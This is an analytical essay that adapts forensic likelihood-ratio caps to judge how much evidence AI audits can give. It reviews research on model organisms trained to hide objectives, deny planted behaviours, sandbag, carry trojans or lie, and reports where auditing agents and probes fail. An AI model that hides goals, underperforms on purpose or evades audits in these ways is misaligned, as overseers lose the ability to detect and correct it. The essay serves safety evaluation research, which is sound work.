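Another way to allow for dependence is the bootstrap. The analyst draws many new data sets at random from the original one, with repeats, and sees how much the error rate changes. She should draw whole people, because drawing individual comparisons would ignore the speakers they share. The subsets bootstrap, common in face recognition, keeps every comparison that involves a drawn person. Fogliato and colleagues prove that this still understates the uncertainty about false matches, because the other person in each comparison stays the same. Their formula implies that for large sets it captures only about a quarter of the variance, so the intervals are about half as wide as they should be. The vertex bootstrap avoids this by keeping only comparisons between people who have both been drawn.

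No bootstrap helps much under complete separation. If the original comparisons contain no errors, neither does any resampled set, so the interval for the error rate shrinks to zero.

Resampling can also remove dependence from the data used to train an LR system. Veneri and Ommen (2022), in *Ensemble of SLR Systems for Forensic Evidence*, proposed drawing subsets with only one comparison per source, building a separate LR system from each subset, and combining the systems. Veneri Guarch (2024), in *Resampling methods for score likelihood ratio based inference for source attribution problems*, developed this approach for handwriting. The analyst divides the writers into three equal groups. Each writer in the first group supplies two documents as a same-writer pair. Each writer in the other two groups supplies one document, and the analyst pairs each document from the second group with one from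 the third. Ten writers with three documents each give 435 possible pairs, but this procedure keeps only three same-writer pairs and three different-writer pairs.

To use more of the data, Veneri Guarch repeated the draw to build 50 systems, then combined them by taking the mean or median of their log LRs, or a majority vote. The training data came from 241 writers and the test documents from another database, of 311 writers. Over 500 repetitions, a single system trained in the usual way gave misleading LRs for 14.1% of same-writer pairs and 2.4% of different-writer pairs, compared with 12.6% and 2.9% for the mean of the 50 systems. When the training data changed, the combined systems also agreed with each other more closely than single systems did.

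These gains are modest, and the increase in false support for a common writer is the more worrying kind of error in a criminal case. The gains also don't justify a higher cap, because fifty draws from the same writers add no new writers and so no independent cases. The test set reuses writers too. Veneri Guarch tested each system on 1,000 different-writer pairs, which have 2,000 places for 311 writers, so each writer appears about six times on average.

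He concludes that collecting more sources adds more independent training cases than collecting more items from each source. But dropping dependent comparisons discards information, and his later simulations suggest a trade-off between removing dependence and keeping enough data to train on. Setting a cap doesn't involve this trade-off, because the analyst can keep every comparison and base the cap on the number of speakers.

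### Using the same cases twice

A second kind of inflation occurs when the same cases train the comparison program, calibrate its scores (convert them into LRs) and set the cap. A program with enough adjustable parameters can separate its training cases perfectly by learning their peculiarities, even if nothing it has learned applies to new cases.

Complete separation happens easily in small sets. If a program takes 19 measurements of each case and weights each one separately, it can almost always separate ten H1 cases from ten H2 cases completely, even if the measurements are random noise. With random noise, the ELUB formula would then give a cap of 10, although the correct LR for any new case is 1. Readings of an AI model's internal activity can easily include thousands of measurements, so complete separation of the training cases is no evidence that a test based on those readings works.

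Calibration is less dangerous, because a simple model with two means and one variance can adapt only a little to twenty scores. An H2 case with an unusually high score still pulls the H2 curve towards itself, which makes its LR look less misleading than it would in a new case. Morrison and Poh accept this in their ELUB calculations, where the same scores train the model and produce the LRs that set the bounds.

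The cleanest solution is to use different sources for each stage. Morrison and Poh's voice data came close, with 105 speakers to train the comparison program and another 61 for calibration and testing. Their glass data had 659 and 320 sources for the same purposes. A laboratory with ten speakers would have only three or four for each stage, so it needs cross-validation, which holds back each test case in turn.

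To test a comparison between speakers 1 and 2, Morrison and Poh remove every comparison that includes either of them. In the design with ten speakers and 100 scores, this leaves 64 scores for training. Removing only the tested comparison would not be enough, because 35 of the remaining 99 scores would involve speaker 1, speaker 2 or both, and the program could learn those two voices before the test.

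Other fields may have the same problem. *Emotion Recognition from Physiological Signals Collected with a Wrist Device* (2023) reports that nearly all researchers in its field use k-fold validation, which holds back one part of the data at a time for testing. Most also record several trials per emotion, so the test data resemble the training data. The paper's own results depended strongly on whether the system had been trained on data from the person being tested. It suggests that high accuracies in the literature might be too optimistic, because researchers may not consistently test on new people.

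To set a cap by cross-validation, the analyst should retrain and recalibrate the system each time without the held-out speakers, then calculate the cap from the LRs of the held-out comparisons. Any choice she makes after looking at all the cases, such as which measurements to use, brings back some of the inflation. Cross-validation also doesn't add speakers, so ten speakers still count as ten even after she has tested all 100 comparisons.

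### Choosing the unit to count

We can solve these problems by counting the units that someone would have to sample afresh to test the claim again. In the usual sampling model, as Vergeer describes it, we first draw sources at random from a population and then draw objects from each source. If the claim is that a system works for speakers in general, a new test needs new speakers, because more recordings of the old ones would repeat only the second step.

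The unit can be smaller if the claim is narrower. In the case of the two sisters, the only question was which of them was speaking, so a new test would use new recordings of the same two women. The five recordings of each sister can therefore count as five cases if they are independent of each other.

The independent unit can also be larger than a person. Fogliato and colleagues found that their intervals were sometimes too narrow on a collection of police photographs. They suggest that photographs of different people taken on the same day may share a camera, background or lighting. If so, fifty people photographed on one day count as fewer than fifty independent cases, and a convincing new test would need photographs from other days. Similarly, if ten clean controls are all variants of one base model, the effective number of H2 cases for a claim about AI models in general may be closer to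 one than to ten.

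## What caps present suites of misaligned AI models can support

Several research groups have published sets of model organisms since 2025. They usually describe a set's size by its number of organisms, but the sets contain far fewer clean controls. Because the upper bound depends mainly on the controls, some of these sets can support only a tiny LR in favour of misalignment, even if the test never makes a mistake. The groups do not report caps, so every bound given below for an AI suite is a new calculation that puts their model counts into the ELUB formulas. The counts and success rates are the groups' own.

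### One hidden objective, built twice

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a single model organism, which the AI company made from its own language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Language models like Claude learn partly from a reward model, another AI system that scores their responses by imitating human judges. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. They trained Claude on documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited errors outside the 47, which convinced them that it had a general aim of pleasing reward models. Further training taught it never to admit this aim.

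Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Three found the objective, and the fourth was the only team without access to the training data. All four teams studied the same model, so n1 is 1 and the result is not a 75% detection rate. The teams also knew that something was wrong with the model and only had to say what. Nobody gave them an ordinary model to see whether they would find a hidden objective there too, so n2 is 0 and ELUB allows no LR other than 1.

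In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues described a copy of this organism built on Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download. They compared it with its earlier training stages, which is a good way to see what each stage did. But those stages are not clean controls, because the training on invented documents came first and the model already revealed its objective when questioned. Two techniques that had exposed the objective at the earlier stages almost never did so after the final stage, which trained the model to hide it.

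We could add the original Llama as a control. With one organism and one control, both ELUB bounds are exactly 1, so even a perfect test on the pair supports neither hypothesis.

### AuditBench

AuditBench provides many cases instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model gives nothing but praise to users who work at Anthropic, and another favours Russia's interests when discussing policy.

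Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, training models either on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, or on 40,000 invented documents about a model that has it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which gave four recipes for each behaviour and 56 models in all. They also made a version of each on a smaller base model, Qwen 3 14B. The models rarely confess when asked directly. After the stronger concealment training, they confessed on about 1 or 2% of test prompts, according to the announcement of the suite.

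The comparison of auditing tools used an investigator agent, another language model (Claude Haiku 4.5) that questions the target over many turns. After writing 25,000 tokens, or word fragments, the agent must list ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeds if a separate model judges that any of the ten is right. The agent investigated every target 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tools available to the agent | Runs that found the behaviour |
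|---|---|
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering a user. In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the target's answer. "Scaffolded" means an auxiliary model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Without that help, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone. Steering directly alters the target's internal activity, here to make it more honest, and it did more harm than good. The averages also hide large differences between the four recipes.

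Sheshadri and colleagues report runs of the agent only on models with a planted behaviour, so nobody can calculate a false alarm rate from their results. They did measure how strongly the untrained Llama shows each behaviour, but only to check that the training had worked. The agent must always make ten guesses, so it cannot clear a model, and an analyst would have to decide what counts as an alarm before measuring a false alarm rate.

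The case studies suggest that false alarms would not be rare. Targets steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they did not have. One model grows more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, which agents mistook for sycophancy. Agents that read the Petri summaries used many of their questions to pursue suspicions from those summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents with only chat access almost never raised.

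### Suites that include controls

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes two games that included both benign models and models that sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during a test. Across the two games, a red team prepared four sandbagging models and six benign ones, and a blue team had to tell them apart. In the first phase of the final game, the blue team put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three benign models and missed one of the two sandbaggers.

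The red team had deliberately made two of the benign models look suspicious. One overused double negatives, and the other sometimes switched languages mid-reasoning. The third benign model, Yew, had no such habits. It was a copy of a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked like a larger model with oddly poor results. The blue team had the same small Llama as a known-benign reference, yet they gave Yew a 95% probability of sandbagging. In the second phase they could retrain the models, and they cleared one of the three benign ones.

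Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate detection rates. Even if a test had separated all four sandbaggers from all six benign models, ELUB would cap the LR at 5.6. In the first phase of the final game, the blue team flagged every benign model and only half of the sandbaggers, so its verdict could not support any LR above 1.

TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on hidden triggers in AI models, produced a balanced set of similar size. Its language-model test set of April 2024 had six clean models and six with a trigger, according to *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025). A detector that completely separated the two groups could support LRs between 1/6 and 6.

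The most careful controls are in a newer and smaller set. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five organisms on Qwen3-8B, each with its own control. An organism misbehaves only when its standing instructions indicate that nobody will review its answers. For example, one then leaves out an obvious danger when a user asks for practical advice. Its control was trained on the same instructions and user messages, but always with a good answer.

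The test trains a model a little further on open examples of the suspected behaviour, with only a small fraction of its adjustable weights free to change. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should pick it up faster. With 5% of those weights free to change, the model organism showed the behaviour more strongly than its control in all five pairs.

Five organisms and five controls would support a likelihood ratio of at most 5. Even that is generous, because Kane and colleagues compared each organism only with its own partner, not with all five controls. They also tested seven AuditBench models against a single control, the unmodified Qwen3-14B, so the cap there is 1.75. They say they have not established the method's false positive or false negative rates.

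The five pairs also show why controls matter. Before trying the new method, Kane and colleagues ran ten older attacks on all ten models. Five planted text at the start of the answer, and the other five had the model speak as a character other than the assistant. The bad behaviour appeared about as often in the controls as in the organisms. Anyone who ran the attacks on the organisms alone could have mistaken those responses for detections. Three of the AuditBench tools work in similar ways, and without clean models we can't tell how much of their success would remain after the same comparison.

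### Caps for existing and imagined suites

The following table assumes complete separation and one imagined error in each group. The first six rows use existing models, but the first and third treat the original model as a control, and the researchers did not test it as one. The controls in the last four rows are hypothetical.

| Validation set | Organisms | Clean controls | Lowest LR | Highest LR |
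|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-objective model and the model it came from | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Seven AuditBench models and Qwen3-14B | 7 | 1 | 1/4 | 1.75 |
| AuditBench and the untrained Llama | 56 | 1 | 1/28.5 | 1.96 |
| Sandbagging games | 4 | 6 | 1/4.3 | 5.6 |
| Kane and colleagues' pairs | 5 | 5 | 1/5 | 5 |
| TrojAI test set | 6 | 6 | 1/6 | 6 |
| One AuditBench recipe with a control for each model | 14 | 14 | 1/14 | 14 |
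| AuditBench with 14 controls | 56 | 14 | 1/53 | 14.7 |
| AuditBench with a control for each model | 56 | 56 | 1/56 | 56 |
| One AuditBench recipe with many more controls | 14 | 107 | 1/14.9 | 100.8 |

AuditBench has 56 organisms but only one control, the untrained Llama. If a test separated the organisms from the control, an auditor could report an LR of up to 28.5 in favour of a model being clean, but less than 2 in favour of its being misaligned. The worst possible result could therefore raise a 10% prior probability of misalignment to only 18%. With a control for each organism, the same result could raise it to 86%.

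More misaligned model organisms strengthen a finding that a model is clean, because they are needed to measure how rarely a misaligned model passes the test. More clean controls strengthen a finding of misalignment. Researchers have put most of their effort into organisms, perhaps because building one takes ingenuity, while a control looks like an unmodified model. But a developer is more likely to dispute a finding of misalignment, which depends on the controls.

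An auditor who wants to report an LR of 100 with 14 organisms needs 107 clean controls, since 106 would give 99.9. With all 56 organisms the auditor needs 101, so the 42 extra organisms reduce the number of controls needed by only six. Even if none of the 107 controls causes a false alarm, they support an LR of only about 36 at 95% confidence.

### When the test makes mistakes

Real tests do not completely separate organisms from controls. With 14 of each, one false alarm with an LR of 7 or more halves the upper bound to 7, and a second reduces it to 4.7. The blue team in the sandbagging game at first wrongly flagged three out of three benign models, so assuming one false alarm in 14 controls is hardly pessimistic.

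Missed organisms weaken the lower bound much more than the upper bound. With 56 organisms, 56 controls and no false alarms, a test that misses half of the organisms has an upper bound of 28 instead of 56. Its lower bound rises from 1/56 to about 1/1.9 if the test cannot distinguish the missed organisms from clean models. A positive result from such a test can still be strong evidence of misalignment, but a negative result is very weak evidence against it.

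The AuditBench agent is in this position. For the bounds below, we treat its success rate as the share of organisms it detects and suppose that it raised no alarms on 56 hypothetical clean controls.

| Tools | Organisms detected | Lowest LR | Highest LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% | 1/1.5 | 20 |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% | 1/2.3 | 32 |

Even with a full set of controls, an audit that failed to find the behaviour could barely support the conclusion that a model was clean. With the untrained Llama as the only control, the upper bound on the LR would be 1.1 for the better set of tools. With chat alone, the agent's findings could not support an LR above 1, because the agent misses too many organisms to offset the one imagined false alarm.

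Both tables also count each of the 56 models as an independent case. The models come in groups of four with the same behaviour, and some behaviours are much easier to find than others. Across all four recipes, using chat alone, the agent identified the models that care strongly about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, and those that defer to users even when the users are wrong in 17 of 64. The recipe also affects how easily a behaviour is found, so the four models in a group are not copies of one another.

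If each organism has a control built with the same recipe and on the same topic, the controls also form groups of four. Counting behaviours instead of models reduces the upper bound from 56 to 14. With a correlation of 0.5 within each behaviour, the design effect leaves about 22 effective organisms and 22 effective controls, for an upper bound of about 22. The published results do not show which value is right. The upper bound falls this far only if the controls are related. If the 56 controls were independent and only the organisms grouped, the upper bound would still be 53, although the lower bound would be about 1/15.

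Sixteen runs on each of 56 models make 896 runs for every set of tools, but repeated runs on a model add nothing to the count because they test the same weights.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tuned their tools on 12 of the models, which cover six of the behaviours, and included those models in the published success rates. They tuned against quick proxy measures rather than the full agent, so the rates may be only slightly inflated. A cautious analyst would still exclude every model with one of those six behaviours, leaving 32 models and eight behaviours. If she then counted by behaviour, assumed one hypothetical matched control for each, and assumed that the agent still found 58% of the behaviours, her upper bound on the likelihood ratio would fall from 56 to 4.6, even if no control produced a false alarm.

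### Using organisms as controls for one another

A suite with no clean models can still supply H2 cases if the hypothesis is narrow enough. Let H1 be that a model has one particular behaviour, such as loyalty to Russia, and H2 that it does not. AuditBench then has four H1 cases and 52 H2 cases, because the models with the other 13 behaviours presumably lack this one. Under complete separation, the upper bound on the likelihood ratio is 42. If each behaviour counts as one case, instead of each model, there are one H1 case and 13 H2 cases, and the upper bound is 7.

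Measuring the likelihood ratio of the agent's guesses for each behaviour would need no new models. Somebody could run the agent again and compare its ten guesses with all 14 behaviours instead of only the planted one. The ratios might be low for the vaguer behaviours. If the agent listed flattery for every model that flatters and for half of the other 52, that guess would have a likelihood ratio of only 2, but the present scoring would show a perfect success rate for flattery.

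Kane and colleagues gave each of their five model organisms a little extra training on each of the five behaviours. In five of the combinations the training matched the organism's own behaviour, and in the other 20 it did not. Four of the five organisms recovered nearly all of their own behaviour after matching training, and mismatched training did not have the same effect. The fifth behaviour was laziness, or stopping partway through a list of tasks, and none of the organisms picked it up easily, including the one that already had it.

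With one miss among five matches and no false alarms among 20 mismatches, the upper bound on the reported likelihood ratio is 14. But the 20 mismatches come from only five models, and counting models instead of mismatches lowers the bound to 4.

The narrower hypothesis doesn't cover what an auditor usually wants to know, which is whether a model has any hidden aim. Results from models with other planted behaviours don't show how a clean model would score on that question. Even for the narrow hypothesis, these models may not represent clean models well, since their training has changed them in ways that ordinary training would not.

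### What counts as a clean control

Nobody can certify that a model has no hidden aims. Kane and colleagues define their control models as ones "believed not to have the hidden behaviour", which is probably the most anyone can honestly claim. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove Llama's existing quirks before planting new ones, so an agent may find a real problem that nobody planted.

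Such problems occur in practice. Kane and colleagues studied two models that nobody set out to build as model organisms: Gemma3-27b-it, a publicly released model that expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which under certain prompts claims to have run code that it has not run. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar for hidden triggers. Models often develop weaknesses by learning misleading shortcuts from their data, and an attacker may be able to exploit these "natural trojans" just like planted ones.

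It therefore makes sense to define a clean control relative to a stated behaviour. Qwen3-32B can serve as a control for apparent distress, as it did for Kane and colleagues, even though it may have other problems. It is hard to see what would qualify as a control for the broad hypothesis that a model is misaligned in some way. Auditors therefore have good reason to state H1 as narrowly as the purpose of the audit allows.

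The labels also have to be final before the test begins. Suppose a test flags one of 14 controls, and the researchers look closer and decide that this control may have the behaviour after all. If they drop it, 13 controls remain with no false alarms, and the upper bound rises from 7 to 13. They may be right about that control, but rechecking only the flagged controls will make a bad test look better than it is. It would be fairer to examine all 14 beforehand by some other method.

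A misaligned model whose behaviour has been trained away would be a poor control. Reese and colleagues report that removing a trigger without damaging the model is still unsolved, and that defenders cannot be sure a repaired model is completely clean. If the test flagged a repaired model, we could not tell whether the result was a false alarm or a correct detection of what was left.

The original Llama has the opposite weakness, because it lacks both the misaligned behaviour and the extra training that every AuditBench model went through. A program that only recognises traces of extra training would therefore separate the two groups completely. The red team in the sandbagging game retrained some of its benign models partly to stop the blue team from winning this way.

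AuditBench provides an example. While checking the first versions of their models, Sheshadri and colleagues found that some did not stop at the end of an answer and went on to invent the user's reply. The fault appeared in 2,240 of 11,060 transcripts, and all but five of the affected transcripts came from models given one of the two kinds of concealment training. An error in the data for that training caused the fault. They corrected the data, retrained the models and reran their experiments.

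A detector that relied on the invented replies would have scored well on half of the suite without learning anything about hidden behaviours. It would also have wrongly flagged a control that had gone through the same faulty training, which would have revealed the mistake. The untrained Llama would not have revealed it, because that model does not invent replies.

### What building more controls would involve

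For small models, computing time is not the obstacle. Each of Kane and colleagues' training runs took about 125 minutes on one processor, so 107 controls would need about 223 processor-hours. That is less than the 291 they used to test their five organisms and controls. Models the size of Llama 3.3 70B would need considerably more computing time.

The harder part is making the controls comparable. Kane and colleagues came close, but their controls had only half as many training examples as the organisms, because an organism had to learn both when to misbehave and when not to. For AuditBench, training Llama on the same kinds of conversation with ordinary answers would be simple enough. The concealment stage is less clear, since a clean model has nothing to conceal. One option is to train it to deny a behaviour it lacks. The control would then have been through an equally long process and would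 give the same denials as the organisms, but truthfully.

Researchers must also check the models they train. Taylor and colleagues required that a benign model score no more than five percentage points below the model it came from on any task in the game. Without such a rule, nobody could tell whether a model that scored poorly had lost an ability or was hiding it. A referee also read transcripts and the red team's account of the training to look for signs of sandbagging. Two of the three benign models in the final game lost around ten points on a computer-security task, so the red team had to leave that task out for them. If a third of the candidates failed a check of this kind, researchers would have to train about 160 to get 107.

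Near-copies of one model also provide less evidence than the same number of independent models. Suppose an auditor trains all 107 controls from the same Llama model and wants to draw conclusions about models built on other bases. If the correlation between any two controls is only 0.1, the design effect reduces them to about nine independent cases, and adding more variants could never raise that above ten. A hundred controls spread evenly over ten base models, with the same correlation within each group and none between groups, would be equivalent to about 53 independent cases.

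Publicly released models could easily supply such variety, but the controls may then differ from the organisms in much more than the behaviour. Kane and colleagues compared Gemma with Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, which come from three different developers and differ in many ways besides their tendency to express distress. As one organism and two controls, these models would support an LR of 1.5 at most. To get both variety and a fair comparison, researchers would have to plant behaviours and train matching controls on each base model. AuditBench already has organisms built on two base models.

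## When test models differ from the model under investigation

A cap accounts for a small number of validation cases, but it assumes that they come from the right population. Forensic scientists therefore want validation recordings that match the case under investigation in both the kind of speaker and the recording conditions. Without that match, the reported LRs can be badly wrong, however many validation recordings the laboratory has.

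In the earlier example with two normal curves, the correct LR at score x is e^(2x). Suppose the laboratory validated its system on clear recordings, but the disputed recording has background noise that makes all voices sound more alike and raises every score by 1. Both curves move up by 1, so the correct LR becomes e^(2x−2). The system still reports e^(2x), which is about 7.4 times too high. It now reports an LR above 1 for half of all different-speaker comparisons, instead of 16%.

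With ten cases per group, the cap in that example was 5.8, which keeps most of the error out of the reported LRs. In the noisy conditions, a reported LR of 5.8 should be about 4.6. But if the laboratory adds several thousand comparisons of clear recordings, the error grows, because the cap rises enough to permit an LR of 100 when the correct value is about 14.

For AI models, the conditions to match include the model's size, the training that produced the behaviour and the prompts the auditor uses.

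### How the training method affects detection

AuditBench shows the effect of training because it uses four training methods for each of its 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent found the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the models that were easiest to audit and 22.2% on the hardest, averaged across sets of tools. The easiest models had learned the behaviour from invented documents, then learned to conceal it by imitating answers that didn't reveal it. The hardest had learned the behaviour from sample conversations, and their concealment training also penalised confessions.

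The success rate of the best set of tools, chat with scaffolded text completion, depended even more on the recipe. It was 86.6% and 82.6% on the two document-trained recipes. The overall rate was 58.0%, so the average on the two conversation-trained recipes must have been about 31%. The table shows the bounds these rates would give with 14 organisms of one recipe and 14 hypothetical clean controls that cause no false alarms.

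| Organisms | Detected | Lowest LR | Highest LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, concealment by imitation | 86.6% | 1/4.9 | 12.1 |
| Documents, confessions penalised | 82.6% | 1/4.1 | 11.6 |
| Conversations, average of both kinds | 31% | 1/1.3 | 4.4 |

An auditor who validated the tools only on the easiest recipe could report an LR of 1/4.9 when the agent finds nothing. If the model under investigation had learned its behaviour from conversations, the same result would be weaker evidence, with an LR of about 1/1.3.

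Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools only on models without the training that penalises confessions, so the models with that training serve as an accidental test of the tools on unfamiliar training. On document-trained models with the familiar kind of concealment, the five tools that use a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. On models with the unfamiliar kind, the same tools lowered it by three to four percentage points. The tuning may have fitted the tools to the familiar kind of concealment, or the unfamiliar kind may be harder.

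*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found a similar divide with another technique. Model diffing compares a trained model with its original or another reference model. The study's weight-based method subtracts the original weights from the trained ones and keeps only the strongest direction of change, which should contain the planted behaviour. This method did substantially better than earlier methods on AuditBench's document-trained models but stayed near the baseline on the conversation-trained ones.

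AuditBench models also differ in how strongly they show their behaviours, which might explain some of these gaps. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven methods to train 61 small models with harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training until models with the same habit showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the habits with four techniques that read internal activity. Success still varied widely, and the ranking of the training methods changed from one habit to another and sometimes between base models.

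They also trained new models to imitate the organisms' answers, a process called distillation. One of the four techniques uses an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It led to the right habit 41.1% of the time for the original organisms but only 16.3% for the distilled ones. Leaving the distilled models out of the validation set would have made the technique look much more accurate.

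### Misalignment that nobody planted

If a deployed model is misaligned, ordinary training is a more likely cause than a researcher's deliberate effort. This can possibly happen through reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) followed up Anthropic's report of misalignment that emerged this way. They released their trained models, which could be useful H1 cases because the misalignment was a side effect of training.

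Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 model organisms with that of the models they were trained from. Even on seemingly unrelated text, the differences revealed what the extra training had been about. Minder and colleagues consider these traces artificially strong, because ordinary training uses varied data with several aims and should leave weaker, more scattered ones.

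Szablewski and colleagues tried to imitate ordinary training by repeating one stage of the OLMo model's original training with some of the data altered to favour the habit. The activation oracle identified the habit in these models only 10.8% of the time. The models have about a billion weights and the habits are harmless, so the figure may not apply to large models with dangerous aims. It still suggests that organisms can make a test look better than it is.

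Some evidence supports the opposite conclusion. An activation probe is a small classifier that detects a pattern in a model's internal activity, such as one that accompanies lying. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, mostly artificial, in which the text itself showed whether the model's answer was false. They tested the probes on falsehoods that nobody had planted for research and on model organisms that denied having a hidden goal.

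The unplanted falsehoods came from Chinese developers' models answering 90 questions about politically sensitive topics. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) had compiled the questions for *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* because they doubted that models trained to lie resemble models that lie for other reasons. The censored models usually give false or evasive answers but occasionally give correct ones, which suggests that they contain the correct information.

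Hollinsworth and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, where guessing would give 50%. The probes reached at least 98% on five of the six censored models and did worse on the smallest. One type of probe scored between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight organisms, but only 83%, 81% and 63% on the other three.

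So the planted lies were, if anything, harder to detect. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because Hollinsworth and colleagues used only censored answers that another model had judged either almost entirely truthful or almost certainly deceptive. The censored models also answered questions about history and politics, whereas the organisms answered questions about themselves. Both tests separate lies from honest answers by the same model, so neither measures the false alarm rate for clean models.

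### Whether probes transfer

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested whether lie detectors that work on prompted lies also work on trained ones. For the prompted lies, they told 31 openly available models to answer trivia questions falsely. For the trained lies, they built 13 model organisms with seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, and trained them to deny the behaviour when asked. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared.

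Two activation probes and a detector based on the probabilities of the model's answers had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies, but only between 0.50 and 0.65 on the organisms. If a detector makes both kinds of error equally often, a positive result has an LR of 5.7 (0.85/0.15) at a balanced accuracy of 0.85, 1.9 at 0.65, and 1 at 0.50. A fourth detector, which had another model read the organism's written reasoning, still reached 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had deliberately built organisms whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

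Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the same seven behaviours with much better results. They used more training data and different probes, but the choice of measure may also matter. AUROC reflects only how well the scores rank the answers, whereas balanced accuracy also depends on whether the threshold is in the right place. A good ranking is not enough for a reported LR, because a score of 5 must mean the same thing in the model under investigation as in the validation models.

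Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested transfer in both directions within one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Some prompts told the model to deceive, while others only gave it an incentive. A probe trained on instructed deception classified new instructed examples perfectly, but the best balanced accuracy of such probes on spontaneous deception was 0.893, which would give an LR of about 8 if the two error rates were equal. If the laboratory kept adding instructed examples and the results stayed perfect, the ELUB cap would rise indefinitely. A probe trained on spontaneous deception reached a balanced accuracy of 0.980 on instructed deception. These experiments varied the prompts rather than the training, so they don't measure how well probes transfer between kinds of training.

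Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, can also weaken a probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses a case in which probes built for the subject still worked after such training, while deception probes from other subjects got worse. The information was still in the model, but the deception probes no longer read it properly. A validation study done before the training would be a poor guide to how well those probes work after it.

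Even when the test model is the same as the model under investigation, a change of prompt can make a test useless. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model organism to steer customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only if its instructions identified the user as an enterprise customer. At a threshold with a 2% false alarm rate, the probe caught 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers but flagged 2% of the same denials to free users. The LR of an alarm is therefore 94/2 = 47 with enterprise customers and 2/2 = 1 with free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in the free-user role.

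### A cap of 100 when the correct limit is 10

Suppose a test detects all 14 organisms in a suite and raises no false alarms on 107 clean controls. ELUB then caps the reported LR at about 100. The controls are small models with a little extra training, but the model under investigation is a large commercial system. If the test raises false alarms on 10% of clean models of that kind, an alarm is only 1/0.10 = 10 times as probable under H1 as under H2, even if the test detects every misaligned model. If it detects half of them, the LR is 5.

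An LR of 100 would raise a 10% prior probability that the model is misaligned to 92%, while an LR of 10 would raise it to 53%. A 92% probability might justify withdrawing the model, but 53% seems to warrant more investigation.

This problem does not show up in the validation results. A test with a 10% false alarm rate would have only about a 1 in 80,000 chance of producing no false alarms on 107 independent controls, so their absence is good evidence that the rate is lower *among models like the controls*. A thousand such controls would raise the cap to about 930, but the correct limit would still be 10. A 95% confidence limit would not solve the problem either, since 107 controls without a false alarm still support an LR of about 36.

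Even a few controls that resemble the commercial model would be more informative. With ten of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 65%, and with 29 it is 95%. The auditor should analyse them separately from the other 107 controls. If one of the ten causes a false alarm, the ten alone give a cap of about 5, whereas pooling all 117 gives 55.

The mismatch can also make a cap too strict. If the test raises fewer false alarms on commercial models than on the controls, the correct LR may be well above the cap. The number of controls does not indicate whether the mismatch has made the cap too strict or too lenient.

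### Making the validation set more relevant

One partial remedy is to hold out whole groups of organisms, as a voice laboratory holds out whole speakers. With AuditBench, an analyst could train and calibrate a test on three of the recipes, try it on the fourth, and repeat this until each recipe has been held out. She could also hold out each of the 14 behaviours in turn, to check that the test works on behaviours it was not trained on. She does not know which recipe the model under investigation most resembles, so basing the reported LR on the worst result would be safer than basing it on the average.

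Four recipes are still very few. If the commercial model's training were a random draw from the same population of recipes, its misalignment would have a 1 in 5 chance of being harder to detect than under any of the four. With seven training methods, the chance would be 1 in 8. The real chance could be higher, since a commercial developer's training is hardly a random draw from the methods researchers use to build organisms. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each technique on several training methods and base models, including distilled organisms, while keeping the strength of the behaviour constant.

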